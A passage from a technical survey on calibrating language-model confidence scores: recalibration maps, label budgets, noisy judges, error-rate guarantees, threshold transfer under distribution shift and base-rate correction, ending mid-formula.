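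Temperature scaling changes the spread of the scores but cannot move a score across 0.5, because dividing log-odds by a positive T does not change their sign. No temperature can therefore bring Signal B's "low" answers down to 0.20. Zhao and colleagues encountered this limit with stated confidence. On PopQA, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B only from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008. A model that is right 20% of the time would have an ECE of about 0.30 if every answer were given a confidence of 0.5.

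The limit applies when the temperature acts on a single confidence number. Ma and colleagues applied temperature scaling to the probabilities of all possible answer tokens, where the top token's probability can fall well below 0.5. This cut ECE from 0.622 to 0.091 for Llama-3.1-8B on a problem set where the model's accuracy was 35%.

Platt scaling combines the shift and the change of spread. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) argues that there is usually no reason to restrict the map to one parameter, because Platt scaling includes temperature scaling as the special case b = 0. Platt scaling keeps the answers in the same order when a is positive, as it was in all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). It fails when the true curve has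 a different shape. It also fails when nearly all the scores in a small sample are close to 1, where a standard fitting routine can produce an enormous slope.

Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy does not fall as the score rises. It starts with the accuracy at each score and merges neighbouring scores whose accuracies are in the wrong order. Suppose three score levels have ten answers each, with 5, 8 and 6 correct. The second and third levels are out of order, so the method merges them and assigns the three levels probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7. With few labels, the steps between these probabilities follow chance variation in the accuracies.

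### How many labels each map needs

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, compared the maps on Laya, a model that reads a text and gives a probability for each option in a list. They used 1,065 synthetic items labelled by another language model. They divided the items into four groups by question type and number of options, fitted a separate map to each group and averaged the groups' ECEs.

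Temperature scaling needed about 10 labels per group to bring this average below 65% of its original value, Platt scaling 20 and isotonic regression 80. With up to 320 labels per group, Platt scaling did best, at 0.046 compared with 0.078 for temperature scaling. They did not test an intercept shift. Its single parameter mainly sets the average predicted probability, so its accuracy depends on how precisely the labels determine that average.

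Other studies suggest that isotonic regression needs somewhat fewer labels. *BAS* (2026) reports near-best results with 50 to 100 labels and much worse results with 25 or fewer. Ma and colleagues saw large improvements with 50. Isotonic regression gave their answer-token signal a lower ECE than temperature scaling did in all 15 combinations of model and dataset. But recalibration can damage a signal that is already close to the right level. Isotonic regression raised the ECE of one model's P(True) from 0.055 to 0.076.

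Testing on held-out answers matters most for the flexible maps. In one split by Khan and Misri, isotonic regression had an ECE of 0.000 on the items used to fit it and 0.108 on the held-out items. Temperature scaling had ECEs of 0.074 and 0.073.

A single map can also fail when different groups need opposite corrections. Laya was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 0.05 on those with three to five. These errors partly cancelled, so the ECE over all items was only 0.073. Fitting one temperature to all items raised the ECE to 0.173, while fitting one per group lowered it to 0.039.

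### Confidence among mathematics agents

In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied a system in which three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, discuss a mathematics problem. Before each turn, every copy privately gives an answer and a confidence from 1 to 100, and the most confident copy speaks next. The system worked on 4,181 olympiad problems and produced 23,391 gradable answers.

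Average confidence was 0.790, but only 51.8% of the answers were correct. The researchers split the problems in half, fitted maps on each half and tested them on the other. The last row of the table is calculated from the accuracy, for comparison.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | 0.278 | 0.302 | 0.721 | 0.790 |
| Temperature scaling, T = 4.35 | 0.142 | 0.242 | 0.722 | 0.580 |
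| Isotonic regression | 0.008 | 0.208 | 0.720 | 0.518 |
| Constant 0.518 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.518 |

Like Signal B, the raw confidence ranked answers fairly well but had a worse Brier score than the constant. Isotonic regression brought the Brier score well below that of the constant and left the ranking almost unchanged. Temperature scaling left the average confidence too high, probably because it could not bring scores that started above 0.5 down below 0.5, where many of them belonged.

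The new probabilities change what a threshold means. With the raw scores, 75% of answers had a confidence of at least 0.7, and 59% of those were correct. After isotonic regression, only 14% of answers reached 0.7, and 91% of those were correct.

Jiang and colleagues warn that the low ECE after isotonic regression is "partly mechanical". The method sets each output to the share of correct answers at that score in one half of the data. ECE then compares these outputs with the shares in the other half, and the two are bound to be similar when both halves are large and come from the same source. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, it rose to between 0.028 and 0.047, still far below the raw value. The researchers therefore give more weight to the Brier score, which does not use bins.

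The average also doesn't show how calibration error varies with difficulty. Raw ECE was 0.10 on the easiest of ten difficulty levels and between 0.31 and 0.41 on the five hardest. The isotonic map uses only the stated confidence, so it makes the same correction for an easy problem and a hard one with the same score. The corrected probabilities are probably still too high for hard problems and too low for easy ones.

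Jiang and colleagues repeated the analysis with a set of biology questions and with Gemma 4 31B.

| | Raw ECE | ECE after isotonic regression | Raw AUROC | AUROC after isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, biology | 0.167 | 0.023 | 0.637 | 0.630 |
| Gemma 4 31B, biology | 0.438 | 0.008 | 0.537 | 0.540 |
| Gemma 4 31B, mathematics | 0.443 | 0.001 | 0.440 | 0.530 |

The signal with the worst ranking had the lowest ECE in the study, 0.001. Both of Gemma's recalibrated signals stayed close to its accuracy of 49%, with Brier scores of about 0.246, so they were little better than Signal C. In mathematics, Gemma's raw confidence was slightly higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Isotonic regression can merge scores that are in the wrong order, which raises an AUROC of 0.44 to about 0.5, but it cannot add information that the scores lack.

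Gemma's confidence ranked its answers poorly, so it was also a bad way to choose which copy speaks. In mathematics, the most confident copy was correct 36% of the time, compared with 47% for a copy chosen at random from those with valid answers. The researchers did not rerun the system with recalibrated scores.

### How precisely labels fix the level

If a fraction ȳ of n randomly chosen answers is correct, the 95% interval for the accuracy is approximately

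ȳ ± 1.96 √( ȳ(1 − ȳ) / n ).

For an accuracy near 62%, 100 labels give a margin of error of plus or minus 9.5 percentage points, and 1,000 labels give plus or minus 3. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

Accuracy at each score is harder to estimate than average accuracy. If 100 randomly chosen answers were labelled, about 70 would be "high" and 30 "low", giving margins of error of about 9 and 14 points. A signal with ten distinct values would have only about ten labels per value, which is why maps with one or two parameters do better in small samples.

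Small samples also make calibration look worse than it is. Even if every predicted probability is right, the observed accuracy in each bin differs from the average prediction by chance, and ECE counts every difference as an error. Khan and Misri simulated perfectly calibrated scores for each of their groups. In 5% of simulations, the ECE was above 0.195 for the group of 25 items and above 0.052 for the group of 681. The smaller group's actual ECE was 0.154, so it gave no clear evidence of miscalibration.

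### Combining a few labels with many scores

Scores cost far less than labels, and a signal that ranks answers well can make each label more informative about the average. Suppose that 100 random answers happen to include 76 "high" ones, while the full set contains 70%. The sample is slightly too easy, so its accuracy is probably too high. We can correct for this with

estimate = Ȳ − β(S̄ − S̄ₚ),

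where Ȳ is the accuracy in the labelled sample, S̄ is the average score in that sample, and S̄ₚ is the average score in a much larger pool without labels. If S is 1 for "high" and 0 for "low", the best β is 0.6, the difference between the two groups' accuracies. If 66 of the 100 answers are correct, the estimate is 0.66 − 0.6 × (0.76 − 0.70) = 0.624.

With a very large pool, S̄ₚ is effectively known, and the variance of the estimate is

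[ Var(Y) − 2β Cov(Y, S) + β² Var(S) ] / n.

This is smallest when β = Cov(Y, S) / Var(S). Substituting that value gives

Var(Y)(1 − r²) / n,

where r is the correlation between the signal and correctness. In the example, the covariance is 0.56 − 0.62 × 0.70 = 0.126, so r = 0.126 / √(0.236 × 0.21) = 0.57. The variance falls by a factor of 0.68, and 100 labels do the work of about 147. The margin falls from 9.5 points to 7.8. Signals A and B give the same gain because β adjusts to the scale of the scores.

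Statisticians call S a *control variate*. *Prediction-powered inference* applies the same idea to the predictions of machine-learning models. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) cites a 2023 *Science* paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues for the method. In the basic version, S is a predicted label and β is 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is correct on average for any sample size. However, fixing β can waste information. If we treat every "high" answer as predicted correct and every "low" one as predicted wrong, 100 labels give the same precision as about 122 labels alone, rather than 147. With a weak enough signal, a β of 1 would make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone.

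A simpler way to get the same gain is to use the scores when choosing which answers to label. If exactly 70 labels go to "high" answers and 30 to "low" ones, the sample cannot contain too many of either by chance. The variance is then 0.16/100, the same as with the best β. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting with a sample organised by score and adding further corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify the extra work.

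The gain can be small with real signals. For a calibrated signal, the Brier score equals Var(Y)(1 − r²), which gives an r² of about 0.17 for the recalibrated gpt-oss-120b confidence in the mathematics study. With that signal, 100 labels would be as informative as 120 labels alone. With Gemma's confidence, they would be as informative as about 102.

### When the labels may be wrong

Recalibration sets the level of a signal to match the labels, including any errors in them. Many researchers use a language model to grade answers because expert graders are expensive. Suppose such a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If a model is right 62% of the time, the judge will mark about 0.62 × 0.95 + 0.38 × 0.30 = 70% of its answers correct. Grading more answers would make this estimate more precise, but it would still be about 8 percentage points too high.

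If the judge's two rates are known, one can reverse the calculation: (0.703 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.62. Finding the rates requires answers that people have also graded, so *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) calls a human-labelled calibration set essential. It also shows that a judge corrected in this way can give a more precise estimate than the human labels alone, but only for some combinations of accuracy and judge quality. One can also use the judge's verdict as the S in the previous section. With β = 1 and a very large pool, 100 human labels plus this judge's verdicts would give an estimate as precise as one from about 171 human labels alone.

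Without any trusted labels, a single judge of unknown quality cannot settle the level. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, proved this for a *noisy annotator*, a person or program whose labels are sometimes wrong. Suppose that an annotator marks 68% of the "high" answers and 32% of the "low" ones as correct. Several explanations fit these marks equally well:

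| Annotator's error rate | "High" answers truly correct | "Low" answers truly correct | ECE of Signal A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 20% | 0 |
| 10% | 72.5% | 27.5% | 0.075 |
| 0% | 68% | 32% | 0.12 |

Signal A could be perfectly calibrated or quite far off, so these marks do not determine its calibration error. Hanada and Futami give a similar example with scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the same marks are compatible with an ECE of either 1/8 or 5/32.

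Under certain conditions, additional annotators make it possible to estimate both the annotators' error rates and the true accuracy of the answers. With two annotators, the answers are split into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. Each group provides three rates, which are how often each annotator says "correct" and how often both do. The groups must differ in accuracy for these six rates to determine the six unknowns, which are two error rates for each annotator and the true accuracy of each group. With three or more informative annotators, the pattern of agreement is enough without the scores.

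Both methods assume that each annotator says "correct" more often for right answers than for wrong ones. They also assume that annotators make mistakes independently, and that a wrong answer is as likely to fool an annotator when the model is confident as when it is not. Language-model judges may violate the last two assumptions, because two judges from the same family may make the same mistakes and a judge may find a confident mistake more convincing. Jiang and colleagues had two Gemma models recheck decisions by gpt-oss-120b on whether two of the system's answers were equivalent. The larger one agreed in 91% of cases, but the researchers note that the two Gemma models are not independent of each other and that, without human labels, nobody can tell which judge was right.

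Fitting a map to noisy labels can make true calibration worse. Hanada and Futami trained standard classifiers on four tabular datasets, then simulated annotators by flipping some correct labels. Recalibrating to the annotators' average label raised the true ECE in 11 of 12 combinations of dataset and method. On income data, for example, replacing each score with the average label in its bin raised ECE from 0.066 to 0.092, while correcting for the annotators' estimated error rates lowered it to 0.008. But the simulation followed the correction method's assumptions, so the improvement is close to a best case. On photographs labelled by real people, where those assumptions may not hold, ordinary recalibration again moved the scores closer to the annotators' average but further from the reference labels. Correcting for estimated error rates reversed both changes.

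### Guaranteeing an error rate instead

Some users need a set of answers with few errors, rather than a probability for each answer, and can pay experts to label the uncertain cases. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) gives a method for this. The user chooses the maximum share ε of wrong labels to allow in the finished dataset and an acceptable chance α of exceeding it.

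1. Have experts check a random sample.
2. For each possible confidence threshold, use the sample to estimate the share of the whole dataset that would be wrong if one kept the model's answers at or above that threshold. Compute an upper bound on this share that holds with probability 1 − α.
3. Start at the highest confidence and lower the threshold until the bound exceeds ε.
4. Keep the model's answers above that point and have experts label the rest.

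The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the confidence signal. Lowering the threshold can only add errors, so there is a first point at which the true share of errors exceeds ε. The method keeps too many answers only if the upper bound at that point is too low, which happens with probability at most α. For the same reason, each bound only has to be valid on its own, even though the method computes many.

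In the running example, keeping all 700 "high" answers would leave 140 errors, or 14% of the finished set of 1,000. Suppose that experts check 100 random answers and find 14 that are both "high" and wrong. By a normal approximation, the 95% upper bound is

0.14 + 1.645 √(0.14 × 0.86 / 100) = 0.197.

With a tolerance of 20%, the user can keep the "high" answers and have experts label only the "low" ones. At 15%, the bound exceeds the tolerance. Because all the "high" answers share the same score, the method cannot keep just some of them, so experts have to label everything.

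Signals A and B give the same result because only the order of the scores matters. The guarantee holds even with a poor signal, but more answers must go to the experts. The guarantee covers only the dataset as a whole. In the example, each "high" answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, even though the finished dataset has an error rate of 14%.

Recalibration can still reduce the cost if the model is overconfident on one kind of question and underconfident on another, because it changes how answers of one kind rank against answers of the other. Candès and colleagues therefore optionally adjust the scores separately within groups. Khan and Misri's results suggest how much this can matter. They chose thresholds for Laya to target a 10% error rate among the items it answered, but without a guarantee. With a single threshold on the raw scores, Laya answered only 6.9% of items and got 13.0% of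 those wrong. With a single threshold after recalibration by group, it answered 46.3% and got 10.5% of those wrong. Keeping the raw scores and setting a separate threshold for each group worked almost as well, with 45.4% answered and 10.3% of those wrong.

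## Checking the level again when the questions change

A recalibration map records how often answers with each score were right on one set of questions. A threshold chosen to give a 10% error rate relies on the same kind of record. Either can fail on new questions, and the ranking may fail too, depending on what has changed.

### Three kinds of shift

Suppose that a model's accuracy falls from 62% to 30% on a new set of questions. Signal A gave 0.80 to "high" answers and 0.20 to "low" ones, which was right on the old set. It could behave in at least three ways on the new one:

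| What changes | Answers marked "high" | Correct among "high" | Correct among "low" | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (old questions) | 70% | 80% | 20% | 0.77 | 0 |
| Base rate | 53% | 51% | 6% | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Mix of questions | 17% | 80% | 20% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Relation between signal and correctness | 70% | 36% | 16% | 0.60 | 0.32 |

If only the base rate changes, as in the label shift described earlier, AUROC stays the same because it does not depend on the proportion of correct answers. Every probability is now too high, so the curve in a reliability diagram falls below the diagonal. Both values are too high by the same 1.34 in log-odds, so an intercept shift would correct them.

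If only the mix of questions changes, as in covariate shift, the points in the diagram stay on the diagonal, but more answers fall at the lower point. AUROC still drops because most answers now share the "low" score, which produces more ties.

If the relation between score and accuracy changes, the same score implies a different chance of being right. In this example, accuracy rises by only 20 points between the two scores instead of 60, and both ranking and level get worse. The change can't be detected from the scores alone, because 70% of answers are still "high".

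A change in the mix of questions leaves the level unchanged only if a given score corresponds to the same accuracy for every kind of question. Suppose that answers scored "high" are right 95% of the time in history and 50% of the time in law. If two thirds of the "high" answers are about history, 80% are right overall. If two thirds are about law, only 65% are right, even though the model's accuracy in each subject hasn't changed.

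A change in the mix of questions is more likely to invalidate a threshold chosen for a target error rate than the probabilities themselves. A user who tolerates 40% errors could accept every answer on the old set, where 38% are wrong. After the mix changes, accepting every answer gives 70% errors, although every probability is still correct.

### Error limits that fail on harder questions

Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, deliberately created this kind of failure. They sorted multiple-choice school science questions from ARC-Challenge into easy, medium and hard thirds by the model's own uncertainty. Using an equal mix of the three, they chose a threshold meant to keep errors to at most 10% of the answers the model gave. They then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard.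 Because they had sorted the questions by the model's uncertainty, the new mix did not change how likely an answer with a given uncertainty score was to be wrong.

For Qwen3-4B with a single threshold, the average error rate on the harder mix was 9.9%, just within the limit. But 47% of trials exceeded the limit, compared with 11% when the mix stayed the same. With separate thresholds for the three groups, no trials exceeded the limit, and the average error rate was 3.4%. When another model's scores defined difficulty, 31% of trials exceeded the limit with the single threshold and 2% with separate thresholds. Gemma-3-4B, whose scores ranked answers poorly, still exceeded the limit with separate thresholds in 11% of trials under the first definition of difficulty and 7% under the second.

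Differences between existing benchmarks can do more damage. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) studied language models that judge which of two responses is better. The judge reads each pair in both orders, and the system accepts its verdict only if the averaged preference is strong enough. To set the threshold, they added 0.1 for each accepted verdict that was correct, subtracted 0.9 for each that was wrong, and chose the most lenient threshold with a total of at least 1. A threshold that accepts 100 verdicts, for example, qualifies only if at most nine are wrong. This keeps the expected error rate at or below 10% on new comparisons from the same source.

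The guarantee does not cover a different source. These are the results for Qwen2.5-32B:

| Threshold set on | Tested on | Verdicts accepted | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | RewardBench | 98% | 9.8% |
| RewardBench | MT-Bench | 98% | 19.3% |
| RewardBench | Chatbot Arena | 98% | 20.3% |
| MT-Bench | RewardBench | 67% | 3.5% |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot Arena | 51% | 9.0% |
| Chatbot Arena | MT-Bench | 56% | 10.7% |

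The judge is right on 89% of RewardBench comparisons, so a threshold set there rejects almost nothing. It also accepts nearly everything on the other two benchmarks, where the judge is right only 78% to 79% of the time. The signal still ranks verdicts on those benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.74, compared with 0.82 on RewardBench. A threshold moved from a harder benchmark to RewardBench is safe, but it rejects about a third of the verdicts when it could accept nearly all of them.

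Thresholds transferred fairly well between MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, where accuracy is similar. Across four judges, error rates after transfer ranged from 7.9% to 12.2%.

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared datasets with much larger differences in error rate. Four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters answered 50 questions from each of three datasets. They got 93% of answers wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge. Cherif used one dataset to choose thresholds for flagging wrong answers, then measured their F1 score on another. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of flagged answers that are wrong and the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Averaged over six detection methods, F1 was 0.82 to 0.85 when thresholds moved between the two high-error datasets, but 0.06 when thresholds from either one were applied to ARC-Challenge.

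These scores mostly reflect the error rates. Flagging every answer would score 0.96 on TruthfulQA, 0.85 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on ARC-Challenge, so the transfers that seemed successful did no better. Agreement among samples had its highest AUROC, 0.93, on ARC-Challenge, where the transferred thresholds were useless. That AUROC is uncertain, though, because only five answers on ARC-Challenge were wrong, all from one model.

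Ranking can fail as well. Cherif found that three of the six methods tended to rank these small models' answers in the wrong order, and had to reverse their scores. Someone who had tested those methods only on larger models might not have noticed the problem without labels.

### When a transferred threshold accepts nothing

Old labels can also make a system too cautious to be useful. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options per question, and applied them to ARC-Challenge. With the transferred thresholds, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no questions, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 29%, compared with about 70% when its threshold was set on ARC-Challenge.

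For Llama, they then measured how many new labels would repair this:

| Labels from ARC-Challenge | Questions answered, new labels only | Questions answered, new and old labels pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 28% | 34% |
| 100 | 56% | 36% |
| 250 | 68% | 39% |
| 500 | 70% | 42% |

With 25 labels, no threshold could pass the test even if every answer was right. When n answers contain no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is

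1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is 11.3% for n = 25 and falls below 10% only at n = 29. From 100 labels onwards, adding the old data made the system answer far fewer questions.

A second pair of datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, gave no usable threshold. Salem and colleagues attribute this to differences between the datasets. But the system still answered nothing when they used up to 500 labels from TriviaQA itself, so transfer between datasets cannot be the only problem. The signal may not have isolated a large enough group of answers with few errors.

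The relation between signal and correctness can change even when the questions stay the same. With a threshold set under the default prompt, Qwen3-4B made errors on 7% of the ARC-Challenge questions it answered. With a prompt to reason step by step, the error rate at the same threshold was 20%. A new threshold brought the error rate back to 7% but reduced the share of questions answered from 67% to 36%. Rewording the prompt in a formal style had almost no effect.

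### Useful ranking with the wrong level

*CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) measured both ranking and level on 13 datasets of harmful prompts, attacks and ordinary requests. It studied *guardrails*, which are classifiers that decide whether to flag an input. Privacy rules may prevent an operator from reading users' inputs, so the operator can't check the guardrail's decisions. The researchers therefore trained separate models to predict, from an input and the guardrail's decision, whether that decision was right. They tested these models on each dataset after training them on the other 12.

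The average AUROC ranged from 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the guardrail and the model that predicted its errors. Faulkner and colleagues call this high, but 0.55 is close to chance. The best pair, in which the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 assessed GPT-OSS-Safeguard, had the highest AUROC and the lowest ECE. That ECE was still 0.206, so Phi-4's probabilities were typically about 20 points off. Its scores were informative for ranking, since the guardrail was about 37 percentage points more accurate on the highest-scoring fifth of decisions than on the lowest-scoring fifth.

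The base rate probably explains part of this error. GPT-OSS-Safeguard missed 49% of the inputs it should have flagged and wrongly flagged 6% of the others. At those average rates, it would be right about 51% of the time on a dataset of attacks and 94% on a dataset of harmless requests. The 13 datasets include both kinds, so a model trained on 12 of them has to infer the base rate of the 13th from the text in that dataset.

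The scores could still help an operator choose which decisions to accept. A fine-tuned Qwen model could pick out about 36% of the guardrail Qwen3Guard's decisions with an error rate of 10% among them. But finding the threshold for this selection required the outcomes of the test data. An operator who could not label any real inputs could rank decisions by how much to trust them, but would not know how many to accept.

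### A probe that kept its level on one new dataset

The best evidence that calibration can transfer comes from the probe by Xi and colleagues. It read the hidden state between the model's reasoning and its answer. They trained it on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA and also chose its layer and other settings there. For Qwen3-14B, the results were:

| Test questions | Accuracy | ECE of the probe | ECE of stated confidence |
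|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.015 | 0.178 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.014 | 0.529 |
| NQ-Open | 44% | 0.078 | 0.436 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.075 | 0.661 |

On EntityQuestions, the probe stayed calibrated although accuracy fell by 46 points. The gap between average confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE, so the probe's average confidence there must have been between 0.25 and 0.28. If stated confidence was too high throughout, it fell only from about 0.91 to 0.80. The hidden state contained evidence that the model knew far fewer of the answers, but stated confidence reflected little of it.

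Training on TriviaQA outcomes was not enough to make a signal transfer. Isotonic regression on stated confidence gave an ECE of 0.013 on TriviaQA but an average of 0.274 on the other three datasets. For a classifier that used visible features, such as the length of the reasoning and the number of hesitations, ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.332.

The probe had limits too. On SimpleQA, its ECE was larger than the model's accuracy. If the probe consistently overestimated, its average estimate was about 0.14, twice the model's accuracy. For Ministral-3-8B, the second model in the study, the probe's ECE was 0.043 on EntityQuestions and 0.106 on NQ-Open, and it ranked SimpleQA answers weakly, with an AUROC of 0.63. The probe's ranking transferred to a set of mathematics problems, but its probabilities did not.

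Users of commercial models usually cannot read hidden states, so Xi and colleagues trained the model to state the probe's values itself:

1. Sample 20 responses to each training question and score each one with the probe.
2. Replace every confidence number in the response with the probe's score.
3. Discard responses whose wording no longer fits the new number, such as "definitely true" next to 35.
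4. Train the base model of the same family on the remaining responses.

For Qwen3-14B, the average ECE of stated confidence on the three unfamiliar datasets fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and to 0.099 when each response received the average probe score for its question. On SimpleQA, where only 7% of answers are right, the version without this averaging cut ECE about fivefold, to roughly 0.13.

The researchers also tried labelling each question with the share of sampled answers that were correct. These labels estimated the model's accuracy on the training questions better than the probe did, yet the model trained on them had an ECE of 0.227 on the unfamiliar datasets. To find out why, the researchers combined the two kinds of label. When they ranked the questions by the sampled shares but used the probe's range of values, the ECE was 0.233. When they ranked the questions by the probe but used the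 values of the sampled shares, it fell to 0.145. Calibration on the unfamiliar datasets therefore depended mostly on how the labels ranked the training questions.

Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's ranking reflects information in the hidden state, which the trained model can also use on new questions. The model would have to memorise, question by question, any differences in accuracy that the hidden state does not show. In support of this, the models fitted labels more closely when the labels followed the probe's order. But a rival method, which trained stated confidence directly on outcomes, had a better AUROC and Brier score on the unfamiliar datasets, though its ECE was slightly higher, at 0.125.

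The probe also missed errors that the model made consistently. In a multiple-choice test, the researchers asked each question with the options in four orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe gave that answer an average confidence of 0.67. A new topic with many such errors could make the probe poorly calibrated even if the questions looked familiar.

### Why some levels transfer

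Similar accuracy helped the judges' thresholds transfer, but it does not explain the probe's results. NQ-Open is closer to TriviaQA in accuracy than EntityQuestions is, yet the probe's ECE was over five times larger on NQ-Open. The probe did better on EntityQuestions because its signal fell as far as accuracy did. A signal needs a similar base rate to stay calibrated only if it changes less than accuracy does.

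The type of task also seems to matter. The probe did best when it moved from one set of short factual questions to another, and its level did not hold on mathematics. Kadavath and colleagues and Srey and colleagues also found transfer problems when the type of question changed. None of these comparisons isolates one cause, because the datasets differ in subject, difficulty and format all at once. A user therefore can't tell from a description of a new dataset whether the level will hold, so they have to check some answers.

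### A monitoring routine

1. *Record changes to the system.* A new model version, prompt, answer format or source of questions calls for a fresh check before anyone relies on the old probabilities. The step-by-step prompt shows that this applies even when the questions stay the same.

2. *Track the scores continuously.* Useful quantities are the share of answers in each range of scores, the share that passes the threshold and the mix of question types. A change suggests that the base rate or the mix has shifted. Stable scores do not show that the level is still right.

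3. *Label a random sample at regular intervals.* Compare the number of correct answers with the number that the probabilities predict, using

   z = Σ(yᵢ − cᵢ) / √( Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ) ),

   where yᵢ is the outcome and cᵢ the recalibrated confidence. If the probabilities are right and the sample is reasonably large, z falls outside ±3 in only about 0.3% of checks. A limit of ±1.96 would give at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years with monthly checks.

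4. *Buy enough labels to detect the smallest change that matters.* For Signal A, 240 labels give about an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point drop in accuracy with the limit of ±3. About 149 of the 240 answers should be right, and 130 or fewer would raise the alarm. Detecting a 5-point drop takes roughly four times as many labels. Important types of question need their own check.

5. *Use the same labels to find out what changed.* Plot a reliability diagram and compute AUROC. With 240 labels, Signal A's AUROC has a margin of error of about 0.055 either way, which is enough to tell 0.77 from 0.60 but not from 0.73.

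| What the fresh labels show | Response |
|---|---|
| Points still on the diagonal, different overall accuracy | Keep the map, but reset any threshold that targets an error rate |
| All points off by the same amount in log-odds, AUROC unchanged | Correct the base rate |
| Curve with a different shape, AUROC still useful | Refit the map |
| AUROC close to 0.5 | Replace the signal |

A batch of about 240 labels is also often large enough to refit the map. With Qwen2.5-32B on Chatbot Arena, Badshah and colleagues could accept 38% of verdicts after calibrating on 50 labels, 51% after 200 and 55% after 1,000. With cross-fitting, the same batch can both fit and test the new map. Salem and colleagues' results suggest pooling old and new labels only while there are fewer than about 100 new ones. A threshold set on pooled labels has no guarantee on the new questions.

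The calibration labels need checking too. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 5% of them at random, the share of verdicts accepted in the same Chatbot Arena test fell from 55% to 28%. The error rate stayed below the limit, so a user who watched only the error rate would have missed the problem.

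## Correcting the level with a trusted prior

If a model's accuracy falls from 62% to 30% and nothing else about its signal changes, anyone who knows the new accuracy can correct the probabilities without labelling any new answers. The 30% is a *trusted prior*, meaning outside knowledge of how often the model is likely to be right. It might come from similar models, past results or the difficulty of the questions.

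### Replacing one base rate with another

Let π be the old base rate and π′ the new one. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with score s is correct are

P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [P(s | Y = 1) / P(s | Y = 0)] × π / (1 − π).

The part in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common the score is among correct answers and among wrong ones. If it stays the same, only the last factor changes, so

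new odds = old odds × [π′ / (1 − π′)] / [π / (1 − π)].

In the running example, the prior odds fall from 0.62/0.38 = 1.63 to 0.30/0.70 = 0.43, so we multiply all odds by 0.263. A probability of 0.80 has odds of 4, which become 1.05, or a probability of 0.51. A probability of 0.20 becomes 0.06.

| | "High" answers | "Low" answers |
|---|---|---|
| True frequency on the new questions | 0.51 | 0.06 |
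| Signal A, uncorrected | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Signal A, new base rate put at 30% | 0.51 | 0.06 |
| Signal A, new base rate put at 45% | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Signal B, new base rate put at 30% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

A rough prior can still help. Estimating the base rate at 45% removes about three quarters of the reliability error in the Brier score, while estimating 10% removes only about a tenth. Signal B stays far too high even with the right prior, because the formula assumes the original probabilities were calibrated on the old questions.

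### When the likelihood ratio changes

The correction is exact under label shift, where the distribution of scores among correct answers stays the same, as does the distribution among wrong answers. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) describes a weaker condition, in which these distributions may change as long as their ratio at each score does not.

Label shift is a natural assumption in medicine. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) point out in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* that diseases cause symptoms, so an outbreak can make a disease more common without changing its symptoms. They also warn that neither label shift nor covariate shift holds when an unobserved variable affects both the inputs and the labels. Question difficulty is such a variable for language models, since a hard question can lower both the model's confidence and its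 chance of being right.

If the signal already falls on harder questions, the correction counts the difficulty twice. The probe by Xi and colleagues stayed calibrated when accuracy fell from 73% on TriviaQA to 27% on EntityQuestions. Applying the formula there would have turned a correct probability of 0.50 into 0.12.

A known base rate can expose this kind of failure. In the weak case from the section on unlabelled data, 70% of answers are still "high" but accuracy is 38%. The formula gives 0.60 for "high" answers and 0.09 for "low" ones, while the true frequencies are 0.50 and 0.10. The corrected values average 45%, not the known 38%, which shows that the likelihood ratio has changed. *Shift Happens* proposes adjusting predictions until their average matches the new class distribution. Doing this with an intercept shift gives 0.52 and 0.06, which is closer for the "high" answers but slightly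 worse for the "low" ones.

### Estimating the new base rate from unlabelled scores

Under label shift, the scores themselves can reveal the new base rate. Lipton and colleagues use a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often a classifier gives each output for each true label. With two outputs, this comes down to the label-shift calculation from the section on unlabelled data:

accuracy = (h − f) / (t − f),

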